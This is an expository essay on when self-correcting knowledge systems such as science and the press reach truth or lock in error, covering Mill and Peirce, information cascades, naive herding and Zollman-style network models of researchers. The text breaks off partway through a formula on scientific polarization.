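# When self-correcting knowledge ecosystems converge on truth and when they lock in error

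## What it takes for a knowledge system to correct itself

A knowledge ecosystem consists of the people, institutions and machines that produce, select, copy and check claims in a shared body of knowledge. Examples include science, an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, and a country's press. Nobody in such a system can check more than a small fraction of its claims, so almost everyone relies on others for almost everything. What people end up believing therefore depends heavily on selection, meaning any process that keeps, copies or shows some claims more than others. A claim may be selected because it is true, but also because it is new, comforting or made by someone of high standing, and the people who pass it on often cannot tell why it was selected.

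A knowledge system corrects itself when its own processes reduce belief in false claims, or the use of them, over time. A system can meet this definition even if some errors survive for decades. In the worst case, called lock-in, a false claim persists because it is already widespread, even though the same system would have rejected it under different starting conditions.

### The hope that competition favours truth

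The idea that truth wins a fair contest is old. In 1644 John Milton asked whether anyone had ever known truth to lose "in a free and open encounter". In 1919 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power to win acceptance in "the competition of the market". *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) cites a count of 126 US Supreme Court opinions that allude to the idea.

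The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a fuller argument for it in *On Liberty* (1859). He reckoned that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people are incapable of judging for every one who can, and even that one is capable only by comparison. He argued that people can make up for this by correcting their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience alone is not enough, because people have to argue about what most facts mean. On this view, a belief deserves trust when everybody has had the chance to refute it and nobody has managed to.

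In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that truth has one advantage: people can suppress a true opinion many times, but over the ages others will generally rediscover it, until it reappears in circumstances that let it gain enough strength to survive. He called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood", and counted at least twenty Reformations before Luther's that the authorities put down. Rediscovery favours truth only to the extent that errors don't recur in the same way, and some errors recur just as reliably, such as the perpetual-motion machines that inventors keep proposing.

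The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed self-correction to method rather than debate. In an 1877 essay, excerpted in *Method of Science for Fixation of Belief (Disciplined Inquiry)*, he listed four ways of settling a belief: tenacity, authority, agreeableness to reason, and science. He argued that only science has a right and a wrong way to proceed. A person who settles beliefs by tenacity, shutting out every outside influence, cannot do it incorrectly, because the method's only standard is what that person thinks it requires. Scientific beliefs are tested against something besides the inquirer's wishes. According to Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, Peirce's whole account of scientific progress rests on the idea that scientific methods correct their own errors: the conclusion at any stage may be wrong, but inquirers who keep applying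 the same method will eventually find that out.

*Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux* (Liszka, 2019) defends Peirce's thesis that inquiry converges on truth as a generalisation of the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent observations approaches the true average. Someone who draws beans at random from a huge sack, half of them white, will typically misjudge the share of white beans by about 5 percentage points after 100 draws and by about half a point after 10,000. The estimate improves in this way even if the person drawing is neither clever nor fair-minded.

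The draws have to be independent, though, which makes the analogy with a real community weaker. Suppose n people each report an estimate with variance σ², and any two reports have correlation ρ because the people share some sources. The variance of the average is then σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ², however large n is. If ρ is 0.1, the average of a million reports is about as precise as the average of ten independent ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro apply the same condition to the free press, arguing that a rational listener who hears a great deal of evidence will come to believe the true statement if the evidence is informative and its pieces are independent. Ten newspapers that reprint the same wire story provide no more evidence than the story itself.

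A third version of the hope comes from biology. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, held that knowledge grows the way species adapt, by blind variation and selective retention. "Blind", as Principia Cybernetica Web explains the term, means that whatever generates new ideas does not know in advance which ones will work. People try many ideas and keep a few. Campbell thought this process fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". *Without Miracles* quotes this claim but concedes that some statements of the theory are nearly true by definition. Heintz accepts Campbell's larger project but objects to the assumption that science evolves by blind variation and selective retention.

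Even if Campbell was right about the process, the ideas that survive it may not be true. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, describe variation and selection as the form of explanation most suited to "phenomena of fit". The ideas that survive fit whatever selected them. Engineers keep using a bridge design because it holds up under load, but people may keep repeating a rumour because it holds their attention, whether or not it is true.

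### What a market of ideas selects

In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, Goldman and Cox (1996) turned this worry into an economic argument. They took the market metaphor literally, as the thesis that people will possess more truth in total if only market mechanisms regulate speech than if governments, or private bodies acting outside the market, regulate it too. They concluded that the thesis fails once one is clear about what perfectly competitive markets maximise and takes market imperfections into account.

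A competitive market is good at supplying what buyers are willing to pay for. When buyers of news or advice want accuracy above all, competition pushes sellers to provide it, but it can just as well push them toward entertainment or telling buyers that their side is right. Gentzkow and Shapiro, who are generally more favorable to competition, acknowledge that it strengthens a firm's incentive to give consumers what they want, so its effect becomes ambiguous when consumers want bias.

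Buyers who want truth may be unable to judge whether a message is true even after receiving it, as Goldman and Cox point out. A used-car buyer, by contrast, usually learns the car's quality soon after the purchase. Economists know of conditions under which sellers reveal the quality of their goods unprompted, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. This requires that buyers can verify the information once they have it and that someone can punish lying, as is the case with the weight of a sack of flour. Much of what people read meets neither condition.

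This removes a theoretical guarantee that competition among ideas works, but it doesn't prove that such competition usually fails. Whether it does is a factual question, and the legal scholar Schauer, in *Facts and the First Amendment*, finds little evidence that Milton was right.

### Four steps from an error to its correction

Correcting a false claim takes four steps: someone detects the error, the finding becomes public, it reaches the people who use the claim, and those people change what they do. A system can do one step well and still fail at the next.

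In science, detecting an error often requires a replication, a new test of a published claim with independent data. The best tests are external checks, whose results do not depend on what the community already believes, such as a fresh measurement or a proof that a computer has verified line by line. Incentives can keep errors from being detected even when the technique is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes the economist Roger Koppl's analysis of forensic laboratories, most of which are the only laboratory serving their jurisdiction. The staff know that prosecutors prefer to hear of a match between the suspect and the crime scene, and no second laboratory examines the sample. In a gaming experiment Koppl ran with the same incentive structure, the error rate was two-thirds lower with three competing senders of reports than with one. The players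 were not forensic scientists, but the result suggests that some errors survive because nobody has a reason to look for them.

A finding can correct a knowledge system's errors only if it is made public. In 2004 the American broadcaster CBS obtained photographs of soldiers abusing detainees at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and postponed its broadcast at the military's request. It aired the story about three weeks after obtaining the photographs, once it had learned that the *New Yorker* was about to publish. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain such cases with a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat. Suppose that N firms hold the same damaging story, that a firm printing it alone would earn R, and that suppression is worth V to the government. The government must pay every firm at least R for its silence, so it can suppress the story only if V is at least N times R. Each extra outlet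 makes suppression more expensive. The argument applies to scoops, which are valuable to whoever prints them. Failed replications seldom are, and journals and authors publish positive results more often than negative ones. This tendency, called publication bias, acts as a publication filter between what researchers find and what others can read.

Published findings still have to reach people, since, as Mill wrote, facts and arguments have no effect on a mind until someone brings them before it. During the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal of the 1870s, which mainly involved Republican congressmen, readers of Republican newspapers were much less likely in the early weeks to learn the important facts than readers of Democratic ones, although the facts were in print. Corrections to scientific papers can also fail to reach readers. Claims pass into later work mainly through citations, which are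 references in one paper to another, usually as support or background. A journal can formally withdraw a paper with a retraction or correct part of it with an erratum, but neither changes the papers that have already cited the original. Goldman and Cox mention a 1995 study of physics journals in which errata did not appear very effective at stopping a published mistake from spreading. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, add to the problem because they can repeat a claim to readers who will never see the paper or its retraction.

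Finally, people who receive a correction may not act on it. They may lack the means to judge it, or they may agree with it but keep quiet. Mill thought that social stigma did more than the law to protect prevailing opinion in England, because people whose income depends on the good will of others risk losing that income if they dissent openly.

Since a correction must pass all four steps, their failure rates compound. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of errors would be corrected. Perfect detection would raise that only to 51%. If only one reader in ten heard of a correction, better laboratories and journals could not raise the figure above 10%.

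### Agreement, persistent error and lock-in

Agreement is easy to observe in a knowledge ecosystem, but it is not very informative. When most people accept the same claim, each may have good evidence for it or may have copied a neighbour, and counting them doesn't show which.

A persistent error is a false claim that has stayed in use for a long time, for whatever reason. Perhaps nobody has yet built the instrument that would refute it, or the correction is under way but slow. In either case, the error would have persisted whether it started out with few believers or many.

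An error is locked in when it survives because many people held it at the start, and the same community, with the same evidence and habits, would have dropped it if fewer had. Mill saw this pattern in religion, remarking that the causes which make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. Lock-in is hard to demonstrate in any single historical case because we can't observe what would have happened if fewer people had held the error at the start.

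A small model makes the definition exact. It is an illustration and not a finding; nobody has fitted it to data. Let x be the share of a community that holds a false claim, k the strength with which people imitate the majority, and c the rate at which holders abandon the claim because a correction has reached them. Then x changes over time according to

dx/dt = k x(1 − x)(2x − 1) − c x

The product x(1 − x) measures how often holders and non-holders meet. The factor (2x − 1) is the holders' lead over non-holders, positive when holders are the majority and negative when they are not, so imitation always helps the larger camp. The last term is correction, where c combines the four steps into one number. If half as many people hear of corrections, c halves. Correcting a claim by asking what most colleagues think is a form of imitation, so it counts toward k rather than c.

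The share stops changing when x is zero or when k(1 − x)(2x − 1) equals c. The left-hand side is largest at x = 3/4, where it equals k/8. If c is greater than k/8, correction outweighs imitation at every level of belief, and the claim dies out even if everyone believes it at the start. Lock-in is possible only if c is below k/8, in which case the equation has two solutions, x = (3 ± √(1 − 8c/k))/4. The lower one is a tipping point, and the upper one is where a locked-in claim settles.

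| Correction rate c | The claim dies out if it starts below | Otherwise it settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.05k | 56% | 94% |
| 0.10k | 64% | 86% |
| 0.12k | 70% | 80% |
| above 0.125k | any share | it always dies out |

With c at 0.10k, then, two communities with identical habits can end up in opposite states. A community where 60% believe the falsehood at the start loses it entirely, while one that starts at 70% ends at about 86%. The second community keeps a steady minority of about 14% who know better, so the presence of informed dissenters doesn't mean a correction is coming. They would have to grow to more than 36% of the community to dislodge the error, which is close to what Mill meant by a truth gathering enough strength to survive.

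A large increase in the rate of correction can also have little effect. Raising c from 0.05k to 0.12k more than doubles the rate but lowers the locked-in share only from 94% to 80%. A reformer might reasonably give up at that point, just short of the rate at which the claim would collapse. An onlooker could also easily mistake slow correction for lock-in. In the model, the claim eventually collapses with c at 0.13k, but its fall from 90% to 60% takes more than ten times as long as it would with c at 0.25k, and the share stays near 75% for most of that time.

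The equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and that c is fixed. But people probably look less hard for errors in what all their colleagues accept, which would make lock-in easier than the table shows. The equation also doesn't explain how a false claim becomes widespread. A false claim that starts with a handful of believers always dies out in this model, so something other than imitation of the majority has to spread it past the tipping point. One possibility is an information cascade, in which people decide in sequence and each rationally follows earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

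## Models of people who copy earlier choices

In 1992, economists working independently showed how a crowd of rational people can settle on the wrong answer even though its members together hold more than enough evidence for the right one. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and 100 diners who arrive one after another. Everyone starts out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being the better restaurant and B has a 49% chance. Each diner also has a private signal, meaning evidence that the others cannot see directly, and all the signals are equally reliable.

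Suppose that 99 of the signals favour B, but the diner whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner can infer the first one's signal, which cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% prior probability that A is better and goes there too. She would have done so whatever her own signal was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people eat at A. If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm she does to later diners by ignoring her signal the "herd externality".

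### The first three people

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, built a version that can be solved by hand. Their model describes people adopting a behaviour, but it applies equally well to accepting a claim. The claim is true or false with equal probability. People decide in turn whether to accept or reject it, and each wants only to be right. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability p, independently of the other signals, where p is above one half. People see all the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them, and anyone who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin.

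By Bayes' rule, a favourable signal multiplies the odds that the claim is true by p/(1 − p), and an unfavourable one divides them by the same factor. When p is 0.6, the factor is 1.5.

Ann, who goes first, starts at even odds and follows her signal. Bob can infer her signal from her decision. If Ann accepted and Bob's signal is also favourable, he accepts too. If his is unfavourable, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

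Now suppose that Ann and Bob have both accepted the claim, and that Carol's own signal is unfavourable. She knows that Ann's signal was favourable. She is less sure about Bob, who might have had an unfavourable signal and tossed a coin. If the claim is true, the chance of two acceptances is p[p + (1 − p)/2], or p(1 + p)/2. If it is false, the chance is (1 − p)[(1 − p) + p/2], or (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. Carol divides the first by the second and then multiplies by (1 − p)/p to take account of her own signal. Her odds that the claim is true come to

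(1 + p)/(2 − p),

which is greater than 1 whenever p is greater than one half. So Carol accepts the claim against her own evidence. At p = 0.6 her odds are 8 to 7, which makes her only 53% confident, but that is still better than rejecting.

Carol would have accepted whatever her signal, so Dan, the fourth person, learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as Carol and also accepts, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade. Two rejections at the start produce a cascade of rejections. If Ann and Bob disagree, their signals cancel, and Carol decides as if she were first.

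### The chance of a wrong cascade

Suppose that the claim is in fact true. After two people have decided, there are three possibilities:

- both accept it, with probability p(1 + p)/2, and a correct cascade begins;
- both reject it, with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, and a wrong cascade begins;
- they disagree, with probability p(1 − p), and the process starts again.

Let W be the chance that the queue ends in a wrong cascade. Since a disagreement leaves the next person where Ann began, W must satisfy W = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 + p(1 − p)W, which gives

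W = [(1 − p)(2 − p)/2] / [1 − p(1 − p)].

At p = 0.6 this error rate is 0.28/0.76, or about 37%. A person who followed only their own signal would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching the queue lowers the error rate by only about 3 percentage points, however long the queue is.

| Signal accuracy p | Error of one person alone | Chance of a wrong cascade | Error if 101 signals are visible |
|---|---|---|---|
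| 0.51 | 49% | 48.7% | 42% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 36.8% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 19.2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 6.0% | under 0.01% |

The last column is for someone who can see 101 earlier signals and follows the majority. In that case the law of large numbers works as Peirce hoped, and the error tends to zero as the queue grows. When people can see only earlier decisions, the evidence stops accumulating within a few steps. For even n, the chance that no cascade has begun after n people is (p − p²)^(n/2), which is below 0.1% after ten people even when the signals are almost worthless.

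The outcome also depends on the order in which people arrive. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that two favourable signals followed by two unfavourable ones lead everyone to accept, while the same four signals in reverse order lead everyone to reject.

### Why cascades break easily

A cascade rests on very little evidence, even though it looks convincing from outside. At p = 0.6, an onlooker who sees the first two people accept should be 63% confident that the claim is true. A million more acceptances should not change that confidence, because they reveal no new evidence.

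Suppose somebody then publishes one new piece of evidence against the claim, about as reliable as a single private signal. Confidence drops to 53%, and the next person with an unfavourable signal rejects the claim. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch proved that even a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can break a cascade, however many people have joined it. They also proved that people eventually settle on the truth if there is always some chance of further independent public evidence, so a wrong cascade is permanent only in a community that receives no new public evidence. In their calculations for p = 0.75, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade with probability 0.81 if no public evidence arrives. That rises to 0.86 if one public signal arrives per thousand people on average, and to 0.98 if ten do.

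A public disclosure benefits everyone once a cascade has begun, but a weak one before the first decision can do harm. If the public signal is slightly more reliable than a private one, Ann follows it even when her own evidence contradicts it, and so does everyone after her. Every choice then depends on that one signal, and at p = 0.6 the error rate rises from 37% to nearly 40%.

The 1992 paper cites a possible real case of a reversal, in which 84 growers in a New Mexico village were offered a hybrid seed corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers decided the corn tasted worse. This fits a fragile cascade, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people tried the corn and didn't like it.

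Simple cascades and lasting lock-in both depend on the starting point, but simple cascades are fragile because extra members add nothing to their strength. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch note that a bandwagon becomes harder to stop the longer it continues when people punish dissenters, gain directly from doing what others do, or simply like to conform. A cascade can spread a false claim from two people to nearly everyone, but something else has to sustain the claim once contrary evidence appears.

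### Stronger evidence and finer choices

All the signals in the basic model are equally weak. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) lets their strength vary. A person's log odds are the log odds implied by earlier decisions plus the log odds from her own signal. Signals are bounded if none can add or subtract more than some fixed amount M. Once the log odds implied by earlier decisions exceed M in either direction, no private signal can change anyone's decision. Signals are unbounded if, for any given limit, there is always some chance, however small, of a stronger signal.

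A signal s between 0 and 1 is bounded if its probability density is 1/2 + s when the claim is true and 3/2 − s when it is false, because even the most extreme reading shifts the odds by no more than a factor of 3. If the densities are instead 2s and 2 − 2s, the signal is unbounded, because a reading multiplies the odds that the claim is true by s/(1 − s), which can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero.

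In a 1996 draft of the paper, Smith and Sørensen already had the main result, that wrong herds can arise if and only if private signals are bounded. A herd means that everyone acts alike from some point on. With unbounded signals, a wrong consensus is temporary. Eventually someone receives evidence strong enough to act against it, and later people revise their beliefs because they know that only very strong evidence would lead anyone to do that. With bounded signals, the error can be permanent, even in cases where each person's decision still depends slightly on their own signal. In those cases, the dependence fades so fast that the public never learns the truth.

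Even with unbounded signals, people may take a very long time to learn the truth. When everyone can see the signals, the public log odds grow in proportion to the number of people. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017) proved in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* that the log odds always grow more slowly than that when people can see only decisions. The expected wait until the last wrong decision can be infinite if very strong signals are rare enough. As Bikhchandani and colleagues observe in their survey, no data could distinguish a world in which decisive evidence is extremely rare from one in which it doesn't exist. In practice, whether somebody is likely to get such evidence within a few years matters more than whether somebody will get it eventually.

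Smith and Sørensen also found that learning can fail permanently without a herd. If people want different things, the record of past choices can become so hard to interpret that no one can draw a decisive lesson from it, and people of each type keep splitting between the two actions forever.

A yes-or-no choice also hides most of what a person knows. If Ann could announce that she is 60% confident, and Bob could announce his own confidence after hearing hers, no evidence would be lost and the error would be temporary. The survey describes the economist In Ho Lee's result that wrong cascades always remain possible when people choose from a list of separate options, though the damage shrinks as the list gets longer. It doesn't shrink steadily. Suppose that people can answer 0, ½ or 1, that larger misses are penalized disproportionately, and that p is 0.7. Ann's best answer is then ½ whatever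 her signal, because ½ is closer to 0.7 (or to 0.3) than 0 or 1 is. Her answer reveals nothing about her signal, and everyone after her also answers ½. With five options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. But if p is only 0.51, people still get stuck near the middle even with 49 options.

People choosing from a continuous range of options can still settle on a wrong one if only an exact hit counts. In Banerjee's main model, people search for one correct point on a line and earn nothing for coming close. They therefore have no reason to adjust their choices slightly toward their own evidence, and there is a chance that nobody ever finds the right point, however large the population.

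### Visible results and costly checks

People can often see how earlier choices turned out, but only for options that somebody has tried. In an example the survey takes from Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, option a pays either 1 or −1, option b pays either 2 or −2, and everyone learns an option's payoff as soon as one person takes it. Suppose the first person picks a and it pays 1. A newcomer will switch to b only if she is more than 75% sure that b pays 2. If private signals are too weak to make anyone that sure, nobody tries b, and the community may miss the better option forever. When payoffs are noisy, people can also settle permanently on the worse option after trying both. More precise reviews from earlier customers can even raise the chance of a wrong cascade, because people stop using their own signals sooner.

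Matters get worse when evidence is costly. Suppose that Ann buys a signal and acts on it. Bob won't buy one, however cheap it is, because even a signal that contradicted Ann's would only bring him back to even odds, where copying her is as good as any other choice. Everyone after him is in the same position, so they all copy Ann. If each signal is correct with probability p = 0.6, there is a 40% chance that they are all permanently wrong. If people observe Ann's choice with some error, they can end up less accurate than if each had worked alone. Unbounded signals don't solve this problem. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude from several models that full learning requires an endless supply of people who can get evidence at a cost arbitrarily close to zero.

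In *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025) model people who can pay for a public test after seeing their private signal. A successful test proves the claim true and earns the tester a bounty, but a true claim can fail the test. The process always ends in either proof or a permanent cascade, so testing doesn't always prevent a cascade.

In one version of the model, testing eliminates wrong cascades when the claim is false but makes them more likely when it is true. A person with a favourable signal, who would otherwise have accepted the claim and started a correct cascade, may run the test instead. If the test fails, people who choose after her may abandon a true claim. A larger bounty can raise both the chance of proof and the chance of this mistake, so paying for more tests is not always safe when a test can fail to confirm a true claim.

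An easier remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's decisions. Banerjee shows that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to such a rule. If the first 101 people decide in isolation, each with a probability p = 0.6 of being right, the next person can follow their majority and be wrong only 2% of the time. The early deciders are worse off, because each is wrong 40% of the time. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior so that the juniors could not follow their elders.

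### Counting copies as independent evidence

Carol's reasoning depended on knowing that Bob had watched Ann. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, model people who overlook this kind of influence and treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only the chooser's own evidence. A rational diner who sees 100 people go to restaurant A in sequence infers at most two signals in its favour, while a naive diner infers 100.

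The error compounds with each person in the queue, even if everyone announces an exact degree of belief. The second person combines her own signal with the first person's. The third adds up both announcements and so counts the first signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, once from the first person, once from the second and twice from the third. The tenth counts it 256 times. The first signal makes up half of the weight in each person's belief from the second person on, and the first two signals together make up three quarters from the third person on, so later evidence may never outweigh misleading early signals.

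*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* reports a simulation in which people received signals of every strength and their actions fully revealed their beliefs. Rational people would always reach the truth under these conditions, but naive people became completely confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, found a gap in the proof of one of the paper's propositions and repaired it without changing the conclusion.

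The rational model cannot produce this confidence. If rational people settle on the wrong restaurant 40% of the time, their average confidence cannot exceed 60%, and if they are 99% confident, they are right 99% of the time. As Eyster and Rabin stress, rational herding therefore can't explain a society that is often sure of a falsehood. Naive herding can, and it also removes the fragility of rational cascades. Someone who thinks she has seen 100 independent confirmations will treat a new piece of contrary evidence as one item against 100, even if it would have broken a rational cascade. Much like lock-in, the error is permanent and becomes more secure with every person who joins. Naive people can even do worse on average than if they had never seen anyone else's choices.

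People don't have to track shared sources perfectly to avoid this. The survey describes a model by the economist Bohren in which some people copy and others decide alone, and nobody can tell who is copying. If people's estimate of the share of copiers is roughly right, the independent deciders eventually overturn any wrong cascade. If people greatly underestimate copying, they can become certain of a falsehood. If they greatly overestimate it, they dismiss even long runs of agreement, and their beliefs never settle.

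### How fast people can learn from one another

Everyone in these queues decides once, whereas scientists and editors return to the same question many times, with new evidence each time. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) analyses a group whose members each receive a new private signal every period and then see what everyone else chose. A wrong consensus in this group is temporary, because private evidence accumulates until someone makes a different choice. But it can last a long time, and it typically persists even after every member's private evidence points to the right answer, because each member sees the others repeat the wrong choice and takes that as evidence against their own signals.

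With normally distributed signals, a group of any size whose members see only one another's actions learns more slowly in the long run than four people who share their signals. In a group of a thousand, this means at least 99.6% of the private evidence is lost. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) shows that learning speed is also bounded in networks where people see only their neighbours, and among people who care about the future.

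One might still hope to do better by giving people cleverer rules to follow. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, proved that no set of rules can speed up everyone beyond a fixed limit. Say that a person learns at rate r if the chance of a mistake after t periods shrinks roughly as e^(−rt). With two possible answers and signals of accuracy p, at least one member of any network learns no faster than

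(2p − 1) × log[p/(1 − p)],

where log is the natural logarithm. The size of the network, its shape and the members' strategies make no difference. For p = 0.75 the limit is about 0.549, compared with about 0.144 for a person working alone. The lone person's chance of error falls tenfold about every 16 periods, and the slowest member of even the best-organised network needs at least 4 periods for the same improvement. Four people who see one another's signals reach 4 × 0.144, or about 0.58, and so beat every network in which people see only actions.

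The limit comes from a conflict between being right and being informative. To be right nearly all the time, people must go along with their neighbours even when their own signals disagree. But then their choices reveal almost nothing about those signals. If everyone is too reluctant to leave a popular answer, there is some chance they will all stick with a false one forever.

A large group can get close to the limit if all its members follow their own evidence when it is decisive and otherwise copy the previous period's most popular answer. Selfish people won't keep to this rule, though, because each would do better by always copying the popular answer.

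Brandl's theorem still allows faster learning in some cases. It limits only the slowest learner, so half the group can always report their latest signal, however often it is wrong, while the other half learns from them at a speed that grows with the size of the group. If people can see their neighbours' signals as well as their actions, the limit for rational people rises in proportion to the largest number of people whom anyone can observe. The limit can disappear if there are two equally good ways of giving each answer, because people can then give the answer they believe and reveal their latest signal by which of the two ways they choose.

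## Models of researchers who share their results

People in a cascade go wrong because they see what others chose but not the evidence behind the choice. Researchers publish their data, so they would do better if they kept collecting it on every method. But they seldom test a method they think is inferior.

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modelled this problem in 1998. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applied their model to scientists. Suppose that doctors can choose between an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, and a new one. The new treatment is in fact slightly better and works with probability 0.5 + ε. The doctors know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is the better one.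 In every round, each doctor

1. gives n patients whichever treatment she currently favours,
2. sees her own results and those of the colleagues she has links to, and
3. updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

If a test of the new treatment produces s successes among n patients, everyone who sees it multiplies their odds that the new treatment is better by

[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε)]^(2s − n).

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. Results from the old treatment don't change anyone's beliefs, because everyone already knows how well it works. So if every doctor's belief that the new treatment is better falls below one half, they all stop using it, no more evidence about it arrives, and the community is locked in to the old one.

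### How bad luck ends the testing

Zollman gives an example with four researchers. Only two of them, C and D, think the new treatment is better, so only they test it. Each gets a mildly disappointing result, which has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result multiplies everyone's odds that the new treatment is better by 2/3, so the two together multiply them by 4/9.

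| Researcher | Belief in the new treatment before | Belief after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

All four researchers now prefer the old treatment and will never return to the better one, even though none of them made a mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

If D had not heard about C's result, her belief would have fallen only to about 56%, and she would have run another test. A second disappointing result would have stopped her, but she had a 60% chance of an equally strong favorable result, which would have brought her belief back to 66%.

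### Sparse and dense networks

Zollman then simulated larger groups in three kinds of network, running each setting 10,000 times. In a ring, each researcher hears only from two neighbours. A wheel adds a researcher at the centre who is linked to everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. Rings settled on the better treatment most often, wheels less often and complete networks least often. Complete networks were the fastest to settle, followed by wheels and then rings.

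He also tried every possible network of up to six people. In the six-person networks, the share of possible links that were present predicted success better than any other common measure, and more links meant less success. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one of them would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks were missing at most three of the possible links.

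Links between researchers spread the influence of unlucky results. After poor results from the new treatment, about four times as many researchers changed their choice in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. When only one researcher was still testing the new treatment, she was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round if the network was highly connected. Sparse networks preserve some disagreement while the evidence builds up, but they also slow the spread of good results.

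Temporary diversity of opinion, usually called transient diversity, protects these communities, and having few links is only one way to get it. In a 2010 follow-up, Zollman found that researchers with strong initial beliefs can also provide it, because a short run of bad results doesn't change their minds. But the diversity has to end at some point. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that produce it can do harm by delaying a community's agreement on a successful theory. *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) describes a model of foraging groups in which search was most efficient at an intermediate level of connection. At that level, the foragers split into separate clusters early on, and the clusters merged as information accumulated.

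### Where the effect disappears

The doctors in Zollman's model faced a very hard problem because the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. About 46% of tests of the new treatment on 1,000 patients would produce fewer than 500 successes.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) reran the model with success rates from 50.1% to 70%, between 1 and 6,000 patients per test, and groups of 4 to 100 researchers. It used "Zollman effect" to mean how much more often the ring reached the truth than the complete network did. With ten researchers and 1,000 patients per test, this advantage was under 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5% and above. At 52.5%, only about 5% of tests point the wrong way, so the ring has few misleading results to keep from spreading.

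The effect was largest when groups were small, tests were small and the treatments were nearly equal. It never reversed in the simulations, but the more accurate network could take much longer. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, the ring always found the better treatment and the complete network found it 99.12% of the time. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977.

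As Rosenstock and colleagues point out, it would be odd to tell scientists to share less exactly when good data are scarce. Researchers could instead demand more data before they accept or reject a theory, or some of them could keep testing the method that looks worse. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the less promising option on purpose. The ring did better than the complete network when they did this 5% of the time, but worse when they did it 35% of the time. The better lesson from Zollman's work seems to be that a community needs somebody to keep testing, and that withholding results is a poor way to ensure this because it leaves researchers with less data.

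The history of medicine once seemed to offer a real example. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that a bacterium causes most peptic ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer had reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuited to detecting this kind. Zollman argued in 2010 that Palmer's study had been "too influential" and had led researchers to abandon the bacterial theory too soon.

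Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the string "acid". Earlier claims about specific bacteria had failed to replicate, and surgery to reduce stomach acid seemed to work. Papers in other languages might differ, but this evidence suggests that researchers had nearly abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement example will be easy to find, because misleading results usually start controversies rather than end them.

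### Distrust between camps

Everyone in Zollman's model trusts everyone else's data. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, let trust fall as disagreement grows. Suppose that Ian reports evidence E to Jill, and that their beliefs differ by d. Before his report, Jill thought E had probability P(E). She now gives it the probability

1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E)),

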